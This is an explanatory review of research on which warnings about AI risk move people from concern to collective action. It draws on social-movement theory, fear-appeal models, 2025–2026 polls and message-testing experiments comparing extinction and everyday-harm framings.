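# Which messages move people to collective action on AI risk

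## What has to happen between hearing a warning and acting on it?

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause serious harm by accident, through misuse, or because people lose control of it. One person can do little about it alone, so people who worry about it need others to help them influence governments and companies. Campaigners write articles, leaflets, advertisements and speeches that describe the danger and often ask the audience to do something. Research on whether these messages work draws on political science, social psychology, studies of health warnings, and more recent tests of messages about AI.

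These messages warn of two broad kinds of danger. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Everyday harms are those people can already see or easily imagine in their own lives, such as lost jobs or harm to children. Existential risk usually has greater psychological distance, meaning that it feels further away in time or space, less connected to oneself, or less likely.

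### Framing, requests and demands

Framing means choosing which aspect of an issue to stress, and in what words, without changing the underlying facts. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) wrote that a frame can define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgment and recommend a remedy. His example is the cold war frame in American news, which presented a foreign civil war as the problem and communist rebels as its cause, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression, and recommended American support for the other side.

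An experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells, shows how much wording alone can change people's choices. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the safe programme was described as certain to save 200 people, 72% preferred it to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same programme was described as leaving 400 people to die, 22% preferred it. A text about lost jobs and a text about extinction differ in information as well as wording, so comparing them tests the combined effect of both.

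A request to act is the specific action a campaign asks its audience to take, such as emailing a legislator. A policy demand is what the campaign asks a government or company to do, such as pausing development or requiring tests. One leaflet can contain both, and a reader may well favour requiring tests but never send the email.

Collective action is what people do, alone or in groups, to change a shared condition, such as signing petitions, lobbying, marching, striking or voting. Social psychologists often define it more narrowly. *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008), for example, limits it to protest against a group's disadvantage.

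### The steps, and where people drop out

Before people act on a warning, they have usually noticed it (attention), accepted what it describes as true or likely (belief) and begun to worry (concern). They may then favour a law or a company rule (policy support) and plan to do something about it (intention). The next stage is an observed act that takes time, money or personal risk (action), and some people go on to act again. Concern is easy to confuse with salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think matter most. A voter can tell a pollster that AI worries her a great deal and still rank it well below rent and hospitals.

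Klandermans and Oegema, who studied the Dutch peace movement in the 1980s, divided participation in a mass demonstration into four steps: sympathising with the movement, being targeted by an attempt to mobilise, wanting to go, and overcoming barriers such as illness or work. The textbook chapter *Micromobilization* reports that 74% of the people sampled opposed the deployment of cruise missiles in the Netherlands and 4% went to the demonstration against it. Being targeted seems to have mattered a great deal, since Walgrave and Klandermans (2010) report that nobody the organisers had failed to target took part. But organisers may have approached the likeliest people first, which would make targeting look more important than it was.

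The steps do not always happen in the same order. *Micromobilization* describes interviews with 34 women activists, of whom only 8 had joined on their own initiative. Friends, partners and relatives had brought in the rest, and most of the women who spoke of an ideological conversion had it after meeting other participants. People tend to start with low-risk activities such as meetings and move on to riskier ones. But the sociologists Doug McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen found that past membership of a movement predicted later activism only where the person had formed a strong activist identity and had social ties that sustained it.

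### The free-rider problem

If a campaign wins a law that makes AI safer, everybody gets the protection, including those who did nothing. The economist Mancur Olson pointed out in 1965 that a rational person who wants such a result therefore has a reason to let others do the work. This is the free-rider problem. Riker and Ordeshook (1968), in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, took up the same puzzle for elections, where theorists had concluded that voting usually costs more than the voter can expect to get back. In their account a person acts when

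p·B + D > C

Here p is the chance that this person's act makes the difference, B is the benefit if the cause succeeds, D is the value of taking part itself, and C is the cost. Suppose, with made-up figures, that someone values a testing law at $10,000 and her email has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding whether it passes. Then p·B is one cent. Nearly everyone values ten minutes of their time at more than that, so if she spends ten minutes writing the email, D is probably the reason.

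B can also include benefits to other people. Someone who counts the lives of strangers, or who thinks extinction is at stake, may set B so high that even a one-in-a-million chance of making a difference is worth ten minutes. In theory, this gives warnings of extinction an advantage over warnings of smaller harms, but only among people who believe the warning and actually weigh a huge stake against a tiny chance.

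| Term | What it stands for | Messages that try to change it |
|---|---|---|
| p | The chance that this act matters | News that a vote is close, or that earlier campaigns won |
| B | The benefit if the cause succeeds | Accounts of how bad or how likely the harm is |
| D | The value of taking part | Appeals to duty, anger, shared identity or the company of friends |
| C | Time, money and personal risk | A ready-written letter, a link, a meeting close to home |

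Critics objected that D makes the theory a tautology, because anyone who votes is assumed to have had a D large enough to make them vote. Ordeshook replied in a commentary of the same title, *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting* (2006), that hunger is just as private a motive, yet nobody calls it a tautology to explain a restaurant visit by hunger. The reply is partly fair, but hunger has signs other than eating. A researcher who credits a message with raising D needs to measure duty or belonging separately from whether people act.

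Another complication is that p is similar to, but not the same as, collective efficacy, the belief that people acting together can bring about the change they want. News that a million people have signed a petition makes the group look stronger but makes another signature look less necessary. Van Zomeren and colleagues cite the psychologist Robert Folger for a related worry that people with too much faith in success may expect the change to come whether or not they take part.

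After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, residents formed an organisation to stop the plant restarting and to monitor the clean-up. Only 13% of those who agreed with its goals took part. *Micromobilization* lists the reasons that the other 87% gave the sociologists Edward Walsh and Rex Warland. Of these non-participants, 26% had not known that the organisation existed, 8% had never been invited, and 5% felt that others could do the job. That 5% is perhaps too low an estimate of free riding, because few people will admit to leaving the work to their neighbours. Even so, about a third of the non-participants had never got as far as considering whether joining was worthwhile, because no request had reached them.

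### Identity, injustice and efficacy

The formula leaves open where D comes from. Van Zomeren and colleagues proposed an answer in their social identity model of collective action, which combines three motives that earlier researchers had often treated as rivals. Identity is a sense of belonging to a group. Injustice is the perception that the group is treated unfairly, or anger about that treatment. Efficacy is the belief that the group can solve its problem by acting together. Identity is central in the model because it motivates action directly and also makes people more likely to feel injustice against the group and believe in its strength.

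Across 182 samples, the average correlation with collective action was .35 for injustice, .34 for efficacy and .38 for identity, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In the 27 samples that measured all three motives, the direct path from identity to action was .21. The indirect path through injustice adds about .07 (.26 × .28) and the one through efficacy about .05 (.19 × .28), for a total of roughly .34. More than a third of identity's influence therefore runs through the other two motives. Anger or resentment correlated more strongly with action (.49) than an unemotional perception of unfairness did (.34).

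These averages overstate the link with action, because van Zomeren and colleagues counted approval of protest and intentions to join it as collective action. For behaviour alone, including self-reported behaviour, the correlations were .21 for injustice, .25 for efficacy and .30 for identity. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since people who march may come to feel that they belong. Van Zomeren and colleagues argued that this cannot be the main explanation, because studies that allowed causal inference found effects of about the same size as those that did not. But they included studies where a motive merely predicted later action among those that allowed causal inference, and causal evidence remains scarce. Agostini and van Zomeren (2021) repeated the analysis with 403 samples and 123,707 people, adding morality as a fourth motive. In their online supplement, *Coding Western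 vs. non-Western*, they coded only 30 of 820 effects as allowing causal inference.

The model should be applied to AI with some care, because the 2008 synthesis covers research up to mid-2007 on groups with a definite grievance, such as farmers, students or ethnic minorities. Injustice and efficacy were more closely correlated with action when the grievance was new and specific, like a sudden tax, than when it was long-standing. AI is new in that sense, but a threat to all of humanity supplies no obvious "us" and "them". Campaigners have to build a group identity or borrow one from an occupation such as illustration or software engineering.

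### Threat and efficacy

Kim Witte, a communication scholar who studied health warnings, proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992) to explain why frightening messages work in some studies and backfire in others. In her model, people first judge how severe a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they stop there. If it seems serious, they then judge whether the recommended response works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy).

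Perceived threat determines how strongly people respond to a warning, and perceived efficacy, their belief that acting will help, determines whether they address the danger or only their fear. Someone who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen will buy sunscreen, which Witte calls danger control. Someone who fears it but thinks nothing will help will avoid the subject, deny the risk or resent the message, which Witte calls fear control. People switch from danger control to fear control at a critical point, when perceived threat begins to outweigh perceived efficacy. So when perceived efficacy is moderate, making a message more alarming increases compliance up to that point and reduces it after that.

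Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, extended the model to technological hazards. Testing for radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, was cheap and easy, but the American public responded little because householders underrated the threat. Witte put nuclear accidents and DNA technology, which people dreaded and poorly understood, in the opposite category of high threat and low efficacy. AI catastrophe seems to belong in that category too.

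Witte's model fits collective action poorly in one respect. She wanted to help officials prompt precautions without panic or outrage, and she classed "angry protests" by a reactor's neighbours as fear control, alongside denial, whereas a movement wants people to protest. The responses she recommends are also mostly ones that work for a person acting alone, such as using sunscreen. An email to a legislator works only if other people write too, so response efficacy becomes largely a matter of collective efficacy. *The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy* (2021) cites several meta-analyses that support the links from threat to fear, from fear to intention and from intention to behaviour. It also cites a 2006 complaint that nobody had yet tested the model as a whole.

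### An invented example

In a hypothetical campaign that reaches 10,000 people, half are concerned about AI and 1% of those concerned send an email, which makes 50 emails. If a better description of the danger raised concern to 60%, the campaign would get 60 emails. If a better request doubled the rate of action to 2% while concern stayed at 50%, it would get 100. With the rate of action still at 1%, all 10,000 people would have to be concerned to produce 100 emails.

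The calculation doesn't show which improvement is easier to achieve. It also relies on the optimistic assumption that newly concerned people are as willing to act as the rest. If the extra 1,000 people act at a rate of 0.2%, the gain is 2 emails instead of 10. The more frightening text could even reduce the number of emails if it leaves people feeling helpless. If the rate falls from 1% to 0.8%, 6,000 concerned people send 48 emails, fewer than at the start.

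### Four ways to test a message

In a MaxDiff test, people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling messages from small sets, and an analyst uses their choices to rank the messages. Forcing a choice separates messages that would all score "fairly convincing" on a rating scale, and one survey can rank dozens of them. The scores are relative, so if all the messages are weak, the top-ranked one may persuade nobody. The test also has no control group, so it can't measure whether a message changes people's views, and people may pick the statements they already agreed with.

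A dial test is a focus group in which people continuously rate a speech or script as they hear it. Speechwriters value it because it shows which sentences raise or lower an audience's ratings. The groups are small and seldom representative, and the rating of any one line depends on the lines before it. Entman notes that one participant can lead the rest in a focus group discussion. Rating silently partly avoids this problem until the discussion begins. The dials record how much people like what they are hearing in the moment, which may have little to do with what they believe a week later or whether they act.

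A survey experiment randomly assigns people to read different texts and compares their answers to a questionnaire. With enough people, researchers can attribute a difference in the answers to the texts. The disease problem is an experiment of this kind. Such experiments support claims about belief, concern, policy support and stated intention. But the respondents have agreed to read the text, usually see no opposing message, and answer within minutes. Some researchers add a real act, such as a petition to sign on the last page, which brings the result closer to behaviour, but only behaviour that takes very little effort.

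A field experiment randomly assigns real campaign contacts, such as letters, calls or visits, and measures what people then do. It gives the most direct evidence that a message causes action in the place, time and audience tested. If the letters differ in several ways at once, researchers can't tell which difference mattered. Rare acts also require very large samples. In the invented campaign, with 10,000 people in each group, 100 emails against 50 is a clear result, but 60 against 50 could easily be due to chance. Researchers would need about 86,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that smaller difference.

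## Does changing people's minds change what they do?

By late 2026 most Americans agreed that AI could endanger humanity, but few of them considered it one of their most important issues. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in October 2026, 62% of voters said that AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk, about the same share as in August 2025. In May 2023, 61% of Americans believed that AI could threaten civilisation (Reuters, *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say*, 2023). The polls' wording and samples differ, but concern seems to have been high and fairly steady for three years.

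### How many people are worried

The share of people who are worried about AI depends heavily on the question. When Public First, a London research firm, surveyed American adults for Politico in September 2026, 63% said "AI could destroy humanity one day", according to Politico's summary, quoted by Common Dreams. Only 17% thought this almost certain, while 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% were very concerned about a threat to human survival and another 35% were somewhat concerned. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported that a much smaller group told the magazine The Argument that extinction was likely.

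| Poll | Date and sample | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument (Jain) | 29 May–3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico (The Blaze) | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults online | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026, adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
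| Reuters/Ipsos | October 2026, voters | AI could get out of control and risk humanity's future | 62% |

People can be somewhat concerned about a danger they think is unlikely, so the 73% and 27% figures don't contradict each other. But a campaigner who quotes the 73% figure is counting many people who are only mildly worried.

Many people also expect AI to harm others more than themselves. In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults, 48.6% thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, and 24.1% thought it was that risky for themselves (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*). But personal worry about work has grown. Gallup found that 27% of workers feared technology would make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*).

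Some people who worry about AI see nothing they could do about it. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes an October 2026 AP-NORC poll in which 64% of respondents said AI was developing too fast. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the reporters that he feared losing his job to self-driving trucks and brought up the film *Terminator*. He added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". In Witte's terms, he perceives a high threat and has very little sense of efficacy.

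### How AI ranks among other issues

In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but 25% thought so without ranking AI as important. That leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and put AI among their top two issues, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among all voters, 6% put AI in their top two. Rounding makes the 7% imprecise, but people who expect extinction seem little more likely than voters in general to treat AI as a leading political issue.

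Other polls also rank AI low. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), from October, found that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, which placed it 11th of 16 issues, while 84% said the same of the economy. Pew's respondents could call as many issues very important as they liked, which is probably why 44% is so far above Jain's 6%. Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last of 13 issues. The poll's sponsor had no obvious reason to want a low ranking, since it was a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports that on election day, 3 November, about four in ten voters named the economy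 as the top issue and three in ten named the state of democracy, which left about three in ten for all other issues.

The public probably sees AI as a more important issue than it did in 2025, but the increase is from a low base. In the spring of 2026, Gizmodo reported polling, apparently by the firm Blue Rose Research, that ranked AI 29th of 39 issues but found it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other. The September and October rankings can't confirm this rise because the pollsters used different lists and questions. If AI did become more important to people while the belief that it could endanger humanity stayed flat, something else caused the rise, plausibly concern about jobs or data centres.

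### Chatbots that asked people to sign

A poll taken at one moment can't show whether changing people's opinions would lead them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that measured both opinions and actions. The participants were British adults recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The first experiment, in September 2025, had 8,000 participants, and the second, in March 2026, had 9,950. Some people took part in both.

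The researchers assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear war, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Participants rated their support, exchanged between two and ten rounds of messages with a chatbot, and rated their support again. A pop-up window then let them sign the petition with their name and email address. With about a fifth of participants, the control group, the chatbot discussed an unrelated subject such as recycling. The researchers instructed it to persuade the rest to sign without revealing that aim. Both groups had the same chance to sign, so the difference between them comes from the conversation rather than the offer of a petition.

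The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These are large effects on a real action, although signing in a pop-up window takes seconds.

Hackenburg and colleagues then asked whether the kinds of conversation that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures, and found no evidence of this. Because this finding is about messages rather than individuals, people who support a cause may well be more likely to sign than people who oppose it, even if the message that raises support most doesn't gain the most signatures.

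The lack of a correlation doesn't rule out a link, because the experiments compared few conditions, 15 in the first and 8 in the second. With eight points, a correlation has to exceed about .7 to be distinguishable from chance, so the second experiment could easily have missed a moderate link. Small differences between the conditions would also have made any link harder to detect.

Two other results strengthen the case. Supplying information increased the effect on opinions, as earlier research had found, but showed no sign of increasing the effect on behaviour. The gains in behaviour also came mostly from people who already supported the petition. A message full of facts might therefore persuade doubters who still don't sign, while a different message gets existing supporters to act. The polls suggest that AI campaigns have many such supporters to approach.

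The second experiment compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 people in each group and 2,000 in the control group.

| Strategy | What the chatbot tried to do |
|---|---|
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images |
| Implementation intentions | Settle when, where and how the person would act |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values |
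| Commitment escalation | Lead from shared values to a stated intention and then a pledge |
| Anticipated regret | Get the person to imagine regretting having done nothing |
| Information about the issue | Present facts and expert findings on why the cause is urgent |
| Information about impact | Show how one person's act leads to measurable results |
| All combined | Use any or none of the other seven |

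The differences among the eight strategies were small. Hackenburg and colleagues also write that all eight outperformed the strategy most effective at changing attitudes. This is hard to interpret, because one of the eight was giving information about the issue, the classic way to change attitudes. A safer conclusion is that no strategy was clearly the best, not even the freedom to combine them all. Perhaps the psychological theory behind each conversation mattered less than having a patient partner working towards one specific request, which all the conversations had in common.

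### From chatbots to campaign messages

A leaflet or an advertisement is unlikely to raise petition signing by 19.7 percentage points. Prolific participants earned about £12 an hour, so they read the messages, whereas most people who receive a leaflet don't read it. A chatbot can also answer each person's objections as they raise them. The experiments had no group that read a fixed text, so they can't show how much of the effect came from the conversation rather than the arguments. None of the petitions concerned loss of control over AI.

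A doorstep or telephone conversation is a closer match, but humans may be less persuasive than chatbots. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), professional canvassers who typed their side of the conversation shifted attitudes by 6.9 points, and AI shifted them by 5.9 points more. AI also raised more in real donations than the same canvassing firm, so effects on opinion and behaviour can go together. But the donation appeals used facts about what each donation would achieve, which differ from facts about how serious a problem is.

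The effects are unlikely to be the same size here, but the warning against using opinion as a substitute for behaviour probably still applies. It doesn't depend on anything specific to chatbots, and a much larger study of climate messages, most of which involved no conversation, supports it.

### Climate messages in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 messages and exercises that experts had proposed on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Each took at most about five minutes. A control group read a passage of literature instead. Everyone then reported their belief in climate change, their support for climate policies and whether they would share a climate fact on social media.

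The last measure was a tedious task that participants could do to have trees planted. They could work through up to eight pages of numbers, picking out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For each page they completed, the researchers paid to plant a real tree.

| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Gain over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making climate change feel closer | 2.3 points out of 100 |
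| Support for climate policy | Writing a letter to a child to read in the future | 2.6 points out of 100 |
| Willingness to share a fact | "Doom and gloom" messages | 12.1 percentage points |
| Pages completed for trees | None | None |

The messages that did best on the first three measures in this table all reduced the number of trees people earned. A campaign that chose its message by any of those measures would therefore have picked one that made people do less. The frightening messages also seemed to lower support for climate policy among people who started with little belief in climate change.

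The study is less discouraging than that suggests. More than half of the control group completed all eight pages, so a message could not have made people like them do more. The interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and participants may have run out of patience with the survey. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each intervention took, five interventions increased tree planting, including messages about scientific consensus and about changing social norms. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result is tentative and needs further research. The task also differs from collective action, since participants sorted numbers alone at a screen. Someone who has just read about a planetary crisis might sensibly doubt that a few trees will help but still join a march.

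Opinions and behaviour were still related in the study. In every group, people who supported climate policy more strongly also planted more trees. But a message that raises support by two points won't necessarily make anyone act. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025), a later set of trials, found that some strategies did prompt action, though telling people their carbon footprint did not.

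### How to read a test that measures only opinion

Suppose a survey experiment finds that a text about extinction raises concern by five points and a text about lost jobs raises it by two. If the sample was large enough, the extinction text is better at raising concern among people who read it to the end. The result doesn't show which text would bring more people to a meeting, or even which would move AI higher among their priorities, since people can expect extinction and still rank AI low.

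The average can also hide whose views changed. A petition drive might gain signatures if the five points came from sympathisers, but it would gain none for now if they came from sceptics who moved from hostile to neutral. An organiser therefore learns more from a test that reports results separately for people who already agreed than from one with a larger sample and a single average.

Expert judgement can't replace measuring behaviour. Vlasceanu and colleagues describe a linked study in which academics and members of the public forecast the results for the American participants. The academics did better than the public on beliefs and policy support, but neither group could accurately predict the effects on behaviour. Opinion tests are cheap and can screen out confusing or offensive texts. A campaign that wants signatures or phone calls then has to compare the remaining texts by how many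 each one produces.

### When opinion is enough

A campaign may not need many people to act, because politicians watch the polls. Vlasceanu and colleagues cite earlier research in which public support was the top predictor of whether climate policies were adopted. If AI policy works the same way, a message that raises support by two percentage points across a country could matter more than one that fills a meeting hall. But this is a correlation, and governments may shape public opinion as well as respond to it.

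Voting also lets people act on an opinion with almost no extra effort, because someone already going to the polling station has accepted the effort of voting (C in Riker and Ordeshook's formula) and can choose a candidate for their position on AI while there. Candidates have reason to notice, since 61% of the registered voters in Pew Research Center's October survey disliked leaders who supported building data centres nearby, and 8% liked such leaders. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in the November exit polls, though not the most important issue. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas made data centres central to their winning campaigns.

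But this argument has limits. In the same exit polls, most Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their area and still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Most opponents of data centres backed Democrats, but many would have done so anyway, and an exit poll can't separate them from the voters whom the issue swayed. Voters can also connect a candidate with a data centre more easily than with the risk of extinction, because a data centre is a building in a known place that a named official can approve or refuse. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, but the Los Angeles Times noted that President Trump had resisted slowing its development.

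Opinions that have little effect today may still matter after a shock. Jain compares AI with abortion: polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court overturned it. On this view, messages that change people's beliefs today prepare them to respond when an AI disaster or a wave of layoffs makes the issue urgent. Testing this would require following the same people until such a crisis, which a survey taken minutes after someone reads a text can't do.

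## Do people respond more to extinction or to everyday harms?

Some campaigners for stricter AI rules lead with human extinction, which they consider the worst thing that could happen, while others lead with lost jobs or harm to children, which more people can picture. The main direct comparison favours everyday harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans to choose among 18 short messages about AI, and the messages about existential risk came last. They conclude that campaigns should start with jobs and children and build towards wider rules. The ranking is good evidence of which messages people prefer, but much weaker evidence of which would get them to act.

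### How the messages ranked

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote three messages of similar length on each of six themes and ran a MaxDiff test on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages chosen at random. Each person therefore saw each message about three times, and the survey showed each message about 3,500 times in total, enough for a stable average. A score of zero means people picked a message as best about as often as they picked it as worst.

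| Theme | Result |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average score |
| Children | High, with the least variation among its three messages |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest |
| Inequality | More often picked as worst than as best |
| Mental health | More often picked as worst than as best, largely because of one message |
| Existential risk | Lowest average score |

One of the three mental health messages, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," was disliked enough to pull down the whole theme's score. The other two averaged about zero. The existential risk theme also had only three messages, so its low score may partly reflect their wording. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the theme mattered more than the wording, because messages about jobs and children did well whichever persuasive tactic they used, but a better-worded message about extinction could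 still do better.

Their abstract states that existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality, and those aged 35 to 44 paid more attention to mental health than others did. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about jobs and children did best among people aged 65 and over with adult children, and women favoured the messages about children more than men did. With a sample of 1,063, each of these groups is small, so a difference of one place in the ranking may be due to chance.

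### Why a popular message may not be an effective one

Trippenbach and colleagues describe the respondents' task in two ways. In one, people identified the messages that would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. In the other, they picked the messages they found most compelling. These are different judgments, and even the first asks people to predict their own behaviour. In the climate study by Vlasceanu and colleagues, neither academics nor the public could predict which messages would change what people did.

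Like other MaxDiff tests, this one had no control group and did not measure whether people acted. The lowest-ranked message could even produce more action than the highest-ranked one. For example, suppose 800 out of 1,000 people find a message about jobs more compelling than one about extinction, and people act only on the message they prefer. If 1% of the 800 would email a legislator after reading the jobs message, sending it to everyone produces 8 emails. If 6% of the other 200 would email after reading the extinction message, sending that one to everyone produces 12.

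These numbers are invented, but Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups give some support for the low rate of action on jobs. Participants cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the danger with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. In van Zomeren and colleagues' model, they saw a personal problem rather than an injustice against a group, which gave them little reason to act collectively.

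The researchers wanted to find a way to mobilise the public, which gives them a reason to prefer a result where one message clearly outperforms the others. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public concern about AI. Their co-authors are Jai Bhambra of Blue State, an agency that advises campaigns, and Rowan Emslie of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The researchers don't seem biased against the extinction message, though, since they write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. They also call for controlled studies that measure behaviour.

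### Warnings about jobs, tested against a control group

A much larger experiment did test a warning about jobs against a control group. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. They assigned 2,650 participants to read a three-paragraph statement by a fictitious politician, who predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. Another 3,304 read no statement, and the rest read either an optimistic or a balanced one.

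In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The warning raised this share by 6.7 percentage points. All participants could then say whether they were willing to sign one of three real petitions on Change.org, and the warning made no clear difference to their willingness. The best estimate is a rise of 0.8 points, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 3. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered willingness to sign by 3.0 and 3.5 points, which seems to be a larger effect than the warning had.

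One likely reason is that most people already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Two thirds of the control group did, and the warning increased concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic. A message that repeats what most people already believe can easily win a MaxDiff test because people recognise it and agree with it, even if it changes very little.

About 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% signed one on the website. Battiston and colleagues couldn't link those signatures to the statements people had read, so it's unclear whether the warning affected how many people signed. When they surveyed 2,991 participants again about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared. The experiment also took place before Gallup's polling found a rise in American workers' fear of losing work to technology, so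 a similar warning might do better or worse now.

In a May 2024 experiment, a longer text about several everyday harms had a clear effect on opinion. Some of the 3,165 American participants read a mock news article of about 400 words on the risks of AI to jobs, health care, safety and education. Others read an article of similar length about benefits in the same areas, and a control group read only a definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the article about risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points, twice as much as the article about benefits raised them. It also increased the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points. But the researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, so the effect on ordinary readers is probably smaller. Because the article covered several harms together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

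The same difficulty affects the most striking commercial result. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) summarises survey experiments on more than 1,000 political videos. Videos with a populist message about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. The sample script predicts that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, accuses corporations of planning to keep the profits, and promises everyone who loses work a new job, health care and secure housing at the expense of those who profit. Viewers may have responded to the predicted job losses, the accusation against corporations or the promise of support. Supporting a party is also different from joining a campaign about AI.

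These experiments show that warnings about everyday harms can change opinions. But none of them included a separate message about extinction, so they can't show which kind of warning works better.

### Whether arguments about extinction change minds

AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the future of AI, describes four informal polls in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. The polls included about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again.

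In the main poll, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. Excluding a dummy argument used as a control, the average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. This is a small change, and estimates were already high before reading, with an average of 24% and a median of 11%. Only about 25 more people raised their estimate than lowered it, and chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in fifteen.

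The control argument makes the results harder to interpret. Its introduction, shared with the other arguments, presented it as a case that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates. Some people may have skimmed the text or tried to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted. People's ratings of how compelling an argument is were a poor guide even to whether it changed their beliefs, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on MaxDiff tests.

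Counterarguments reversed the effect. In the first poll, each argument came with a list of objections, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. When AI Impacts removed the objections in later polls, estimates rose on average. The sample of 40 people was tiny, but the result matters for campaigns because the public also hears from AI companies and sceptics. Most message tests show people only one side, so they probably overstate how persuasive a warning would be in a real debate. Tests of warnings about jobs may well have the same problem.

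The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to raise public awareness of extinction risks, found a larger effect in 2023. It showed news articles or videos about AI to 500 American and Dutch participants, in ten surveys of 50 people each. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised the estimate by about 4.8 points more than articles did. The Observatory also asked people to list the three most likely causes of human extinction, and on average 40% ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time.

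This study had no control group either. People answered the same questions before and after watching a video about extinction, so they could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find. The 40% figure counts people who moved AI up the list without subtracting any who moved it down, and AI Impacts' polls suggest that many people change such answers in both directions for no clear reason. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because many participants in 2023 were probably hearing the argument for the first time, whereas by late 2026 most American voters already believed AI could endanger humanity.

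Randomised experiments at the University of Zurich using news headlines give firmer evidence that warnings of catastrophe can raise concern about catastrophic risks. Together, these studies suggest that the public does respond to arguments about extinction, but they measured beliefs and concern rather than action.

### Three explanations for the low ranking

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction messages are weak because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Campaigners need to know whether these explanations are right, because each suggests a different remedy. If the messages fail because people avoid thinking about death, for example, describing extinction in more detail would make matters worse.

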